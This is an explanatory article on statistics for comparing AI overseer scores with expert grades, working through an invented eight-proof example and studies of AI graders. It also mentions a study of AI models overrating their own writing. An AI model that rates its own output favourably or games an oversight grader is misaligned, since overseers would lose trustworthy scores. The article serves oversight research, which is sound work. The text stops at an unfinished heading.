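# How to measure agreement between overseer scores and expert grades

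## Overseer scores, expert grades and the ways they can differ

Agreement statistics measure how closely two sets of scores for the same items match. In AI oversight research, an overseer (an AI model, a person, or a person working with a model) scores an AI system's answers, and experts grade the same answers. Expert time is scarce, so researchers usually collect expert grades for a sample and use them to judge whether the overseer's scores could replace expert grades elsewhere. That judgment depends heavily on which statistic they compute.

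The practice has roots in work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed "sandwiching" a model between less capable people, who supervise it, and more capable people, whose judgments the supervisors try to reproduce. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a first version using multiple-choice questions. An answer key replaced the experts, so the share of correct answers was the only measure needed.

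Much of the work that needs an overseer has no answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may differ. It lists proving a mathematical result as crisp. Grading a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is less clear-cut, though. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solution can reach the right final answer despite gaps and unjustified claims, and that many proof problems have no final answer to check.

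One way around this is to ask only whether the answer is correct. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs, labeled each proof correct or incorrect, and accuracy is again enough for such labels. But a nearly complete proof with one real error then gets the same label as a page of nonsense. Mathematical olympiads instead award 0 to 7 points, and German law examiners grade case solutions from 0 to 18. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) explain that they read the whole solution, not just its result, because the rubric gives credit for how the writer ties each element of a legal rule to the facts. Under partial credit, an overseer who gives 5 where the expert gave 6 is neither right nor wrong, so the researcher has to compare two columns of numbers.

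### Tasks, systems and answers

The data form a table in which each row is a task, such as one olympiad problem, and each column is a system, meaning an AI model or one configuration of it. Each cell holds one answer, the overseer's score for it, and one or more expert grades. The reference grade is the expert grade, or the average if there are several.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built a table of this kind to check automatic scores for AI agents that search for sources and write research reports. Six agents each reported on the same 12 research questions, producing 72 reports. Three experts independently rated every report's breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10, and the mean of their ratings served as the reference grade. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has a longer table of 840 solutions by 14 models, each with one grade from human experts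 and another from an automatic grader.

Real tables are often less regular. Nagl and colleagues picked 45 solutions to 15 legal tasks. Each task had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by a model alone. Every solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers, so the reviewers were not always the same from one solution to the next. Each task's author added a fourth grade, which the researchers left out when they measured agreement among the reviewers because the author knew the intended solution.

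For most purposes, researchers can treat such a table as a long list that pairs an overseer score with an expert grade for each answer. Agreement computed over that list is called item-level agreement. Researchers can also average each system's scores first and compare the averages, which is a different measurement.

### What kind of number a grade is

The arithmetic that grades support depends on whether their scale is nominal, ordinal or interval. On a nominal scale the values are only names, such as "algebra" and "geometry", so two graders' choices either match or don't. An ordinal scale puts its values in order but doesn't define the size of the gaps between them. On an interval scale equal steps represent equal amounts, so the difference between 2 and 3 is the same as the difference between 6 and 7.

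The Clock Drawing Test, a quick screen for cognitive impairment, uses an ordinal scale. The patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate depiction). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the order matters when a model does the scoring, since giving a 4 to a drawing worth 5 is a far smaller error than giving it a 1. But the rubric doesn't make the improvement from 0 to 1 equal to that from 4 to 5.

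German law grades are numerical, but the steps between them represent unequal numbers of raw points. The lowest passing grade is 4 out of 18, and Nagl and colleagues note that it requires 50 of the 100 raw points. The bottom four steps therefore cover half of the raw points, and the fourteen steps above them cover the other half. If an overseer's grade is one step too high, the error in raw points is larger near the bottom of the scale than near the top.

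Olympiad points fall somewhere between an ordinal and an interval scale. A marking scheme ties them to particular steps of the argument, so each point has a definite meaning, but a point for setting up the problem may represent less mathematics than a point for finishing it. Researchers who average such grades are treating an ordinal scale as an interval one, and every statistic that uses a mean depends on the same assumption.

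### Three overseers and eight proofs

A small invented example helps show how the statistics differ. In it, experts have graded eight proofs from 0 to 7, and three overseers have scored the same proofs.

| Proof | Expert grade | Lenient overseer | Compressed overseer | One-blunder overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
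| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The mean of a column is its sum divided by the number of entries. The expert grades add up to 28, so their mean is 3.5. The lenient overseer's mean is 4.5, the compressed overseer's is 3.5 and the one-blunder overseer's is 2.75.

The variance measures how widely a column spreads around its mean. To compute it, subtract the mean from each entry, square the differences and average the squares:

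variance of x = [(x₁ − mean of x)² + … + (xₙ − mean of x)²] / n

For the expert grades, the squared differences from the mean add up to 30, so the variance is 30 divided by 8, or 3.75. (Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which gives 4.29.) The lenient overseer's variance is also 3.75, because adding a point to every score raises the mean by a point and leaves the differences from it unchanged. The compressed overseer's variance is only 0.25, and the one-blunder overseer's is 3.94, slightly more than the experts'.

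Means and variances describe each set of scores separately, so overseer scores can match expert grades on both while disagreeing on most answers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, give the example of five essays with reference marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the mean and variance exactly, but ranks the worst essay first and agrees with the reference only on the middle essay.

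Covariance catches this, because it pairs the columns. For each answer, take the distance of the expert grade from the expert mean and the distance of the overseer's score from the overseer's mean, and multiply the two. The covariance is the average of these products:

covariance of x and y = [(x₁ − mean of x)(y₁ − mean of y) + … + (xₙ − mean of x)(yₙ − mean of y)] / n

A product is positive when both graders put the answer on the same side of their own average, and negative when they put it on opposite sides. Proof 1 lies 2.5 below the expert mean and 0.5 below the compressed overseer's, so it contributes +1.25 to their covariance. Proof 8 lies 2.5 above the expert mean and 2.75 below the one-blunder overseer's, so it contributes about −6.9. The calculation uses only each score's distance from its own column's mean, so the lenient overseer's extra point has no effect.

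### Five kinds of disagreement

An overseer's scores can depart from the reference grades through wrong order, an offset, compression, a rare large error or random noise. A simple equation shows how these relate:

score = a + b × reference grade + e

If b is 1 and e is 0, the overseer differs from the experts only by the constant a, called the offset. If b is between 0 and 1, the overseer uses a narrower part of the scale than the experts do, which is called compression. The term e is the difference that remains for a particular answer. It can be zero for almost every answer and very large for one, or small and different for each. If b is positive and e is zero for every answer, the overseer ranks the answers in the same order as the experts. The overseer reverses the order of two answers when their e terms differ in the opposite direction by more than b times the gap between their expert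 grades.

An overseer's average score can match the experts' average even when the two rank the work differently. Yeadon and colleagues had AI models mark 55 scripts of physics essays. Showing the models sample essays with their marks brought the average AI mark close to the human average, but the models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. The models did far better on exam questions and scientific plots, so the failure was specific to essay marking. Inconsistent human marking may also explain part of it, since an overseer can't reproduce a ranking that the markers themselves don't apply consistently.

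Offsets are common and can be very large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would barely distinguish the models. The offset doesn't depend only on the instructions. Ospanov and colleagues gave several models the same grading prompt for olympiad proofs, and one model averaged about 0.7 points below the expert grades while another averaged 2.2 points above. The offset can also change between versions of a model. In Sunkavalli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's.

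An overseer can correctly identify mistakes and still grade them more harshly than experts do. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes an AI grader that often found real mistakes but assigned them a lower rubric level than the teaching assistants did. It also deducted credit for skipped steps that the course's conventions allowed.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of compression in the clock drawings. They tested models from three AI companies on 597 drawings, with about a hundred at each score. The models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 instead of a 0 and the best a 4 instead of a 5. One of the models, GPT-5, still did this after it was given thirty scored examples that covered the whole scale. Its scores were within one point of the reference score on 92 percent of drawings, so a researcher who counted near misses as agreement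 would hardly have noticed the compression. Compression can also affect only one end of the scale. The AI grader in *RefGrader* (2025) gave too many points to olympiad proofs worth 0 to 4 and was more accurate on those worth 5 or more.

Apparent compression needs checking because noise in the reference grades produces the same pattern. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous grader overrated, and almost any second grader will mark those lower, an effect called regression to the mean. Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, which looks like severe compression. To find out how much of it was real, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the models' scores with the second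 rater's. Compression remained in two sets, was absent from the third and was reversed in the fourth.

Rare large errors are a particular risk when grading proofs, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. An overseer who misses that step may give nearly full marks to a proof that deserves one point, though this may happen only once in fifty proofs. People make such errors too. When two experts graded 48 olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues, their grades were within one point on 85 percent of the proofs and more than two points apart on 6 percent.

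Random noise is the part of a score that would change if the overseer scored the same answer again. Sunkavalli measured it by having every model score every essay at least three times, and found that it made up 7.8 percent of the total variance in the scores. The models' general harshness or leniency accounted for 16.7 percent. Another 14.3 percent came from particular models consistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than their usual severity would predict. Averaging a model's repeated scores reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove the model's general severity or its consistent deviations on particular essays.

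Every agreement statistic is sensitive to only some of these five kinds of difference. For example, adding a constant to every overseer score doesn't change the correlation with the expert grades, however large the constant is. Nagl and colleagues report several statistics together for their legal grades, reasoning that each detects a failure the others cannot.

Each of the three invented overseers has one fault and no random noise. The lenient overseer never gives the same grade as the experts, but it keeps all eight proofs in the right order and the right distance apart. The compressed overseer's grades are never more than two points off and have exactly the same mean as the experts'. But it produces many ties (two answers with the same score from one grader), so it cannot tell a proof worth 1 from a proof worth 3. The one-blunder overseer matches the experts on seven proofs but gives a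 zero to the eighth, which is one of the two best.

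## Pearson and Spearman correlation

The size of a covariance depends on the units of the scores. If an overseer marked the proofs out of 70 instead of 7 and multiplied every score by ten, its covariance with the expert grades would be ten times larger, although its opinion of the proofs would be the same. The Pearson correlation, written r, removes the units by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the square root of a variance.)

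r = covariance of x and y / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Pearson's r always lies between −1 and 1. If each answer is a point on a plot of overseer scores against expert grades, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. When r is near 0, a straight line is almost no help in predicting scores from grades or vice versa.

For the compressed overseer, the eight products of distances add up to 7, so the covariance is 7 divided by 8, or 0.875. The standard deviations are 1.94 for the experts and 0.5 for the overseer, so the correlation is 0.875 / (1.94 × 0.5), or 0.90. The one-blunder overseer has a covariance of 1.875 and a standard deviation of 1.98, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The lenient overseer's covariance with the experts equals the experts' variance, 3.75, and its correlation is exactly 1.00.

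### Why an offset and compression disappear

Pearson correlation stays the same if an overseer replaces every score y with c + d × y, where d is positive. Like the lenient overseer's extra point, c doesn't change the scores' distances from their mean. Those distances are multiplied by d, which multiplies both the covariance and the overseer's standard deviation by d and leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, an overseer who reported 3 plus a tenth of the expert grade would also have a correlation of 1.00, even though all eight scores would fall between 3.1 and 3.6.

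The compressed overseer gets 0.90 instead of 1.00 because it uses only two different scores. The distance between those scores doesn't matter. If the overseer gave the first four proofs 0 and the last four 7, its correlation would still be 0.90. Correlation therefore can't be used to distinguish an overseer who avoids the ends of the scale from one who uses only the ends.

Compression is harmless to the correlation only if the overseer's noise shrinks with it. In the equation score = a + b × reference grade + e, if e is unrelated to the reference grade, the correlation is

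r = b × SD of reference grades / √(b² × variance of reference grades + variance of e)

If e is always zero, r is 1 for any positive b. With the variance of the eight expert grades and a noise variance of 1, r is 0.89 for an overseer who uses the full scale (b = 1) and 0.44 for one who uses a quarter of it (b = 0.25), because the score differences due to the grades are smaller while the noise is the same.

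### One blunder and other outliers

A single proof halves the one-blunder overseer's correlation. Changing one overseer score changes the sum of products by the size of the change times the distance of that proof's expert grade from the expert mean. Proof 8 is 2.5 points above the mean and the overseer scored it 6 points too low, so the sum falls by 15, from 30 to 15. Errors on very good and very bad answers therefore lower r more. A four-point error on proof 8, a 2 instead of a 6, would give an r of 0.75, while a four-point error on proof 4, in the middle of the range, would give 0.81.

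A single blunder lowers r less in a larger table. With ten copies of each proof and still only one blunder, r would be 0.94. A low correlation in a small validation sample may therefore reflect either one blunder or general unreliability, and plotting the scores is the quickest way to find out which.

An outlier can also raise the correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with made-up scores that noisily follow the human scores. Adding one point at (100, 100), far from the others, raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99, because the cluster and the distant point act almost like two points, and a straight line always fits two points.

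Outliers can distort correlations in real data. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalyzed results from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests automatic measures of translation quality against human ratings. They correlated the average scores of whole translation systems. One automatic measure, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without two outliers. YiSi-2 had given a low score to an obviously bad system, but its scores for the remaining twenty were unrelated to their quality. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, which pulled the correlation down to −0.77. Without that system, it was 0.13.

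When removing outliers, Mathur and colleagues look only at the human scores, because a point that doesn't fit the joint pattern of human and automatic scores may be an error by the automatic measure, which is what the test is supposed to find. They divide each human score's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and drop a system when the result exceeds 2.5. For the eight expert grades, the result is at most 0.84, so every proof stays. Dropping proof 8 because the overseer's score for it looks odd would delete the one-blunder overseer's only mistake and raise its correlation to 1.00.

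### Spearman correlation

The Spearman correlation, written ρ (rho), is the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of one set of ranks × standard deviation of the other)

The lowest score in a column gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on. Tied answers each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The experts gave proofs 1 and 2 the same grade, so both get rank 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

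| Proof | Expert rank | Lenient overseer | Compressed overseer | One-blunder overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Applying the Pearson formula to these columns gives 1.00 for the lenient overseer, 0.88 for the compressed overseer and 0.41 for the one-blunder overseer. Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n), but it is exact only when there are no ties. For the compressed overseer, it gives 0.89 instead of 0.88. The error grows with the number of ties, and overseers who score on a five-point scale produce many.

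Spearman suits ordinal grades because it uses only their order. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI models overrate their own writing, used a tie-corrected Spearman correlation for this reason to compare AI scores with human annotations. Any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves ρ the same, so converting German law grades back into raw points, for instance, could change Pearson but not Spearman.

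Spearman also limits the effect of an extreme value because it uses only ranks. Suppose an overseer agrees with the experts on all eight proofs, but someone types its score for proof 8 as 66 instead of 6. Pearson drops from 1.00 to 0.56, but Spearman only drops to 0.99 because proof 8 still ranks at the top. However, Spearman is even lower than Pearson for the one-blunder overseer, whose score of 0 moves one of the two best proofs to last place and shifts every other proof up. On a short scale such as 0 to 7, the most important errors are usually errors of order, and Spearman is not robust to those.

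### Where Pearson and Spearman part

Pearson and Spearman differ most clearly when the overseer's scores always rise with the expert grades, but along a curve. For example, if seven proofs have expert grades from 1 to 7 and the overseer scores them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, Spearman is 1.00 because the order is perfect, but Pearson is 0.88 because the points don't lie on a straight line. This difference doesn't matter for picking the best proof, but it does for averaging the overseer's scores, because the top proofs will dominate the average.

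They can also differ when the relation is roughly linear but noisy, particularly if the answers fall into groups of nearly equal quality. Suppose the average expert grades for six answers are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, and the overseer gives 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0. No score is off by more than 0.2, and Pearson is above 0.99. But the overseer has reversed the order within each group, so Spearman is only 0.54. In a ranking, a gap of 0.1 between neighbors counts as much as the gap of 4.8 between the groups.

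According to Mathur and colleagues, WMT originally used Spearman as its official statistic. It switched to Pearson in 2014 because Spearman heavily penalized automatic measures for swapping systems whose human scores were almost the same. But Pearson is sensitive to outliers, as described above.

Pearson and Spearman can both be high even when scores are noisy. In an example by Deutsch and colleagues, noisy linear scores have high Pearson and Spearman correlations but a lower Kendall's tau, which counts correctly ordered pairs. Scores that are perfectly ordered but follow a curve have high Spearman and tau but a lower Pearson. The researchers call Spearman a compromise and advise reporting Pearson and Kendall together when both a linear match and correct ranking matter. If both graders only answer yes or no, Pearson and Spearman are equal.

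### When the answers are all good or all bad

A correlation depends on which answers are sampled as well as on the overseer. For example, if experts grade eight proofs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and an overseer gives them 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 6, every score is off by exactly one point, and Pearson and Spearman are both 0.90. If the sample contains only the four best proofs, both fall to 0.60. With only the best two, both are −1, an artifact of having only two proofs. The overseer's errors stay the same size while the range of grades shrinks, an effect called range restriction. The formula with b and e above accounts for this: as the variance of the reference grades shrinks and the noise does not, r approaches zero. If the expert grades or the overseer scores are all identical, both correlations are undefined because the formula divides by zero.

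*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, shows the effect. AI models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three other models scored from 1 to 5 how well the meaning survived. On a sample of 300 translations, the scoring models' correlations with one another averaged 0.83. The researchers divided the sample by average score into four bands, each about a point wide. Within the bands, from lowest to highest, the correlations were 0.08, −0.20, −0.23 and 0.47. Yet any two models' scores were still within one point of each other 85 to 99 percent of the time.

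The negative values also arise because the bands are based on the average of the same three models' scores, so within a band a high score from one model has to go with lower scores from the others. Scores from the three human linguists who rated the same translations were not used to define the bands, and the correlations between linguists within bands stayed between 0.38 and 0.55.

High ratings may have caused a low correlation in a study of business advice. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 practicing managers rate AI-written decisions for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The model's Spearman correlation with the managers' average was 0.915 for justification quality and 0.898 for respecting the constraints, but only 0.530 for how actionable the decision was.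 The researchers attributed the low figure to restricted range, since actionability ratings averaged 4.10 from the model and 4.61 from the managers, which left little variance to rank.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The managers' ratings were near the top on every criterion, and their average for respecting the constraints was even higher, at 4.66. Actionability differed from the other three criteria because the model's average was also high, while on the others it was between 3.2 and 3.5. With only ten scenarios, a rough 95 percent confidence interval around 0.530 runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.9, so chance could account for much of the gap. The overall Spearman correlation of 0.715 does not show that the model's ratings averaged a full point below the managers'.

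The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared GPT-4o's marking of AI answers to Japanese school tests with human marking. For the open-ended Japanese-language questions, the correlation across the tested models was about zero. The paper attributes this partly to human markers putting nearly all the models at around 25 percent correct, and partly to there being only four such questions.

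Researchers can also widen the range, deliberately or not. Most translations in *M-GATE* score near the top, so Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers from each score band before comparing the models' average score with the linguists'. Pearson was 0.78 and Spearman 0.79. They describe the balanced sample as a more stringent test than everyday scoring. It does test the overseers on bad translations as well as good ones, but a wider spread usually makes a high correlation easier to get. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a cautionary example. Its correlation between human and AI ratings of "guardedness" was 0.78 on 300 samples chosen to cover the range, and 0.63 when the AI ratings came from all 2,500 samples. Some of that difference may arise because the humans and the AI raters had scored the same samples only in the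 first case.

Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated AI scores with expert scores and found values from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Ten are Pearson correlations and three are Spearman. An overseer with a correlation of 0.9 may be better than one with 0.6, or it may have scored an easier mixture of answers. Reporting the standard deviation of the expert grades next to the correlation would help readers judge which.

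### Two small models and nine annotators

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how much a correlation leaves out. Tiwari tested LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on a local computer, as overseers of an even smaller model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote three answers to each of 100 questions, split equally between factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their average was the reference grade. Each overseer scored every answer three times with the same rubric, and Tiwari averaged the three scores.

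The table gives the results with 95 percent confidence intervals. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between score and reference grade. Signed bias is the average gap when each gap keeps its plus or minus sign.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Spearman | 0.258 (0.145 to 0.367) | 0.303 (0.194 to 0.405) |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) |
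| Signed bias | +23.04 (+20.30 to +25.72) | +9.54 (+7.04 to +12.00) |

Both correlations are low. Squaring Pearson's r gives the share of the variance in one column that a straight line based on the other can reproduce, which is about 8 percent for LLaMA and 12 percent for Qwen. Pearson and Spearman are close for each model, so the low values probably aren't due to a curved relation or a few outliers.

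Inconsistent human grades can't explain much of the overseers' low correlation with the annotators either. The correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967, compared with about 0.71 for the linguists in *M-GATE*, so the answers differed enough for people to rank them reliably. The overseers were also consistent. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3 percent of answers, and Qwen did on 92.3 percent. Their correlation with each other was 0.531, higher than either's with the humans, so their scores seem to reflect some shared standard that the annotators don't use. Answer length explains little of that standard, if any, because controlling for length moved LLaMA's correlation with the humans only to 0.265 and Qwen's to 0.364.

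The two overseers are hard to tell apart by correlation alone because their intervals overlap almost entirely. Their errors clearly differ, with LLaMA's scores averaging 23 points too high and Qwen's fewer than 10, but these averages don't affect Pearson or Spearman. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, since Tiwari resampled the 300 answers as if they were independent, although each question had three of them.

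The overall figures also average over large differences between question categories. On factual questions, Pearson was 0.592 for LLaMA and 0.678 for Qwen. On mathematics it was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen, and on reasoning neither exceeded 0.13. Each category has only 60 answers, so the smaller differences mean little. Even for one overseer, a category with lower error can have a lower correlation. Qwen's mean absolute error was lowest on instruction following, at 16.39, where its correlation was just 0.154, and rose to 19.46 on factual questions, where its correlation was highest.

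## Kendall's tau and the treatment of ties

Kendall's tau compares two graders' scores pair by pair. For each pair of answers, it considers only which one the expert graded higher and which one the overseer scored higher, so a gap of five points counts the same as a gap of one. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n answers, so the eight proofs give 28 pairs.

A pair is concordant if both graders put the same answer first and discordant if they put different answers first. A pair that either grader tied is neither. Experts and overseers don't always tie the same pairs, so there are five possible outcomes:

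| Outcome | Symbol | Lenient overseer | Compressed overseer | One-blunder overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | C | 26 | 16 | 20 |
| Discordant | D | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tied by the expert only | Tₑ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tied by the overseer only | Tₒ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tied by both | Tₑₒ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The experts tied proofs 1 and 2, and proofs 7 and 8. The compressed overseer gave the first four proofs a 3 and the last four a 4, which ties six pairs in each group. Two of those twelve ties match the experts'. The other sixteen pairs combine a proof from the first group with one from the second, and the overseer puts all of them in the right order. The one-blunder overseer gave proof 8 a zero, which puts it below proofs 1 to 6. The experts graded all six lower than proof 8, so those six pairs are discordant. The zero also breaks the experts' tie between proofs 7 and 8.

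### Three versions of tau

The statistician Maurice Kendall's original version from 1938, now called tau-a, divides the difference between concordant and discordant pairs by the number of all pairs:

tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₑ + Tₒ + Tₑₒ)

The lenient overseer gets 26/28 (0.93), the compressed overseer 0.57 and the one-blunder overseer 0.50. Even an exact copy of the expert grades would get only 0.93, because the two pairs that the experts tied count in the denominator but never add to the numerator.

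Kendall's correction for ties, tau-b, followed in 1945 and is the version that most statistical software computes:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₑ) × (C + D + Tₒ)]

The first bracket counts the pairs that the overseer separates, and the second counts the pairs that the experts separate. Pairs that both graders tie drop out, so the lenient overseer now gets 1.00. The compressed overseer gets 16/√(16 × 26), or 0.78, and the one-blunder overseer gets 14/√(27 × 26), or 0.53. The one-blunder overseer's Spearman correlation was only 0.41, because Spearman squares rank differences and proof 8 is more than six ranks out of place. Tau-b counts this error only as six reversed pairs.

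Tau-c, from 1953, adjusts for the number of different scores. If k is the number of different scores used by whichever grader uses fewer, then

tau-c = 2 × (C − D) / [n² × (k − 1)/k]

The compressed overseer uses two scores, so the denominator is 64 × 1/2, or 32, and tau-c is exactly 1.00. The lenient overseer gets 0.98 and the one-blunder overseer 0.53. Tau-c therefore ranks an overseer who can only sort proofs into two groups above one who reproduces the experts' whole order. (The formula that Deutsch and colleagues print leaves out the 2, which halves the value.)

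### The machine-translation variants

WMT, the machine translation conference, has also used three variants of its own, all of which leave out every pair that the human graders tied. They differ only in what they do with a pair that the automatic measure tied and the humans did not:

2010 variant = (C − D − Tₒ) / (C + D + Tₒ)

2013 variant = (C − D) / (C + D)

2014 variant = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₒ)

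The 2010 variant counts such a tie as a reversal, the 2013 variant ignores it, and the 2014 variant gives it no credit but subtracts nothing. WMT used the 2010 variant until 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, the 2014 variant from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022. Some organizers left out human ties because they didn't want to penalize a measure for a tiny difference between two translations that people had scored equally. Others left them out because they trusted the human order only when the gap between the scores was large.

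The compressed overseer gets 0.23 under the 2010 variant, 1.00 under the 2013 variant and 0.62 under the 2014 variant, from the same eight scores. The 2014 figure is what it would get on average by breaking its ties at random. Half of its ten wrong ties would become concordant and half discordant, giving (21 − 5)/26. Breaking ties at random would therefore raise its result under the 2010 variant from 0.23 to about 0.62, without adding any information to the scores.

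Deutsch and colleagues showed this with real data. MaTESe, an automatic measure that finds errors in a translation and adds up penalties for them, gives many translations the same score. When the researchers broke these ties at random, MaTESe's result under the 2010 variant rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. Random tie-breaking added only about 0.005 to the result for COMET-22, which predicts a decimal score and almost never produces ties.

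### Credit for correct ties

None of these versions gives an overseer credit for tying two answers that the experts also tied. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed a pairwise accuracy, written acc_eq, where "eq" stands for equality:

acc_eq = (C + Tₑₒ) / (C + D + Tₑ + Tₒ + Tₑₒ)

acc_eq is the share of pairs on which the overseer and the expert reach the same verdict, whether higher, lower or equal. It runs from 0 to 1. A version on tau's scale, 2 × acc_eq − 1, always ranks overseers in the same order.

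In one example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One measure scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four translations tied at 0. Tau-b is nearly the same for both measures, at 0.78 and 0.77. All three WMT variants are 0.78 for the first measure and 1.00 for the second. Acc_eq is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

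On the eight proofs, acc_eq reverses the order of two overseers. The compressed overseer gets 18 of the 28 pairs right (0.64), and the one-blunder overseer gets 21 (0.75).

| Statistic | Tied by overseer only | Tied by expert only | Tied by both | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | No credit | No credit | No credit | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| tau-b | Lowers tau | Lowers tau | Ignored | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
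| tau-c | No credit, adjusted for k | No credit, adjusted for k | No credit, adjusted for k | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 2010 variant | Same as a reversal | Ignored | Ignored | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 2013 variant | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2014 variant | No credit | Ignored | Ignored | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| acc_eq | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The swap happens because acc_eq counts all wrong verdicts equally. The compressed overseer never ranks a worse proof above a better one, but it ties ten pairs that the experts separate. The one-blunder overseer reverses six pairs and breaks one tie. In tau-b, a reversal is subtracted from the numerator, while a tie only enlarges the denominator, so a reversal lowers the score more.

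Splitting acc_eq into four parts makes the difference visible. Precision is the share of the overseer's verdicts of one kind that are right, and recall is the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that the overseer reproduces. The formulas from Deutsch and colleagues give these results for the two overseers:

| | Formula | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on ties | Tₑₒ / (Tₑₒ + Tₒ) | 0.17 | 1.00 |
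| Recall on ties | Tₑₒ / (Tₑₒ + Tₑ) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision on order | C / (C + D + Tₑ) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Recall on order | C / (C + D + Tₒ) | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the compressed overseer scores one proof higher than another, the order is always right, but it gives too many pairs tied scores. The one-blunder overseer puts proofs in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

### Why overseers tie so often

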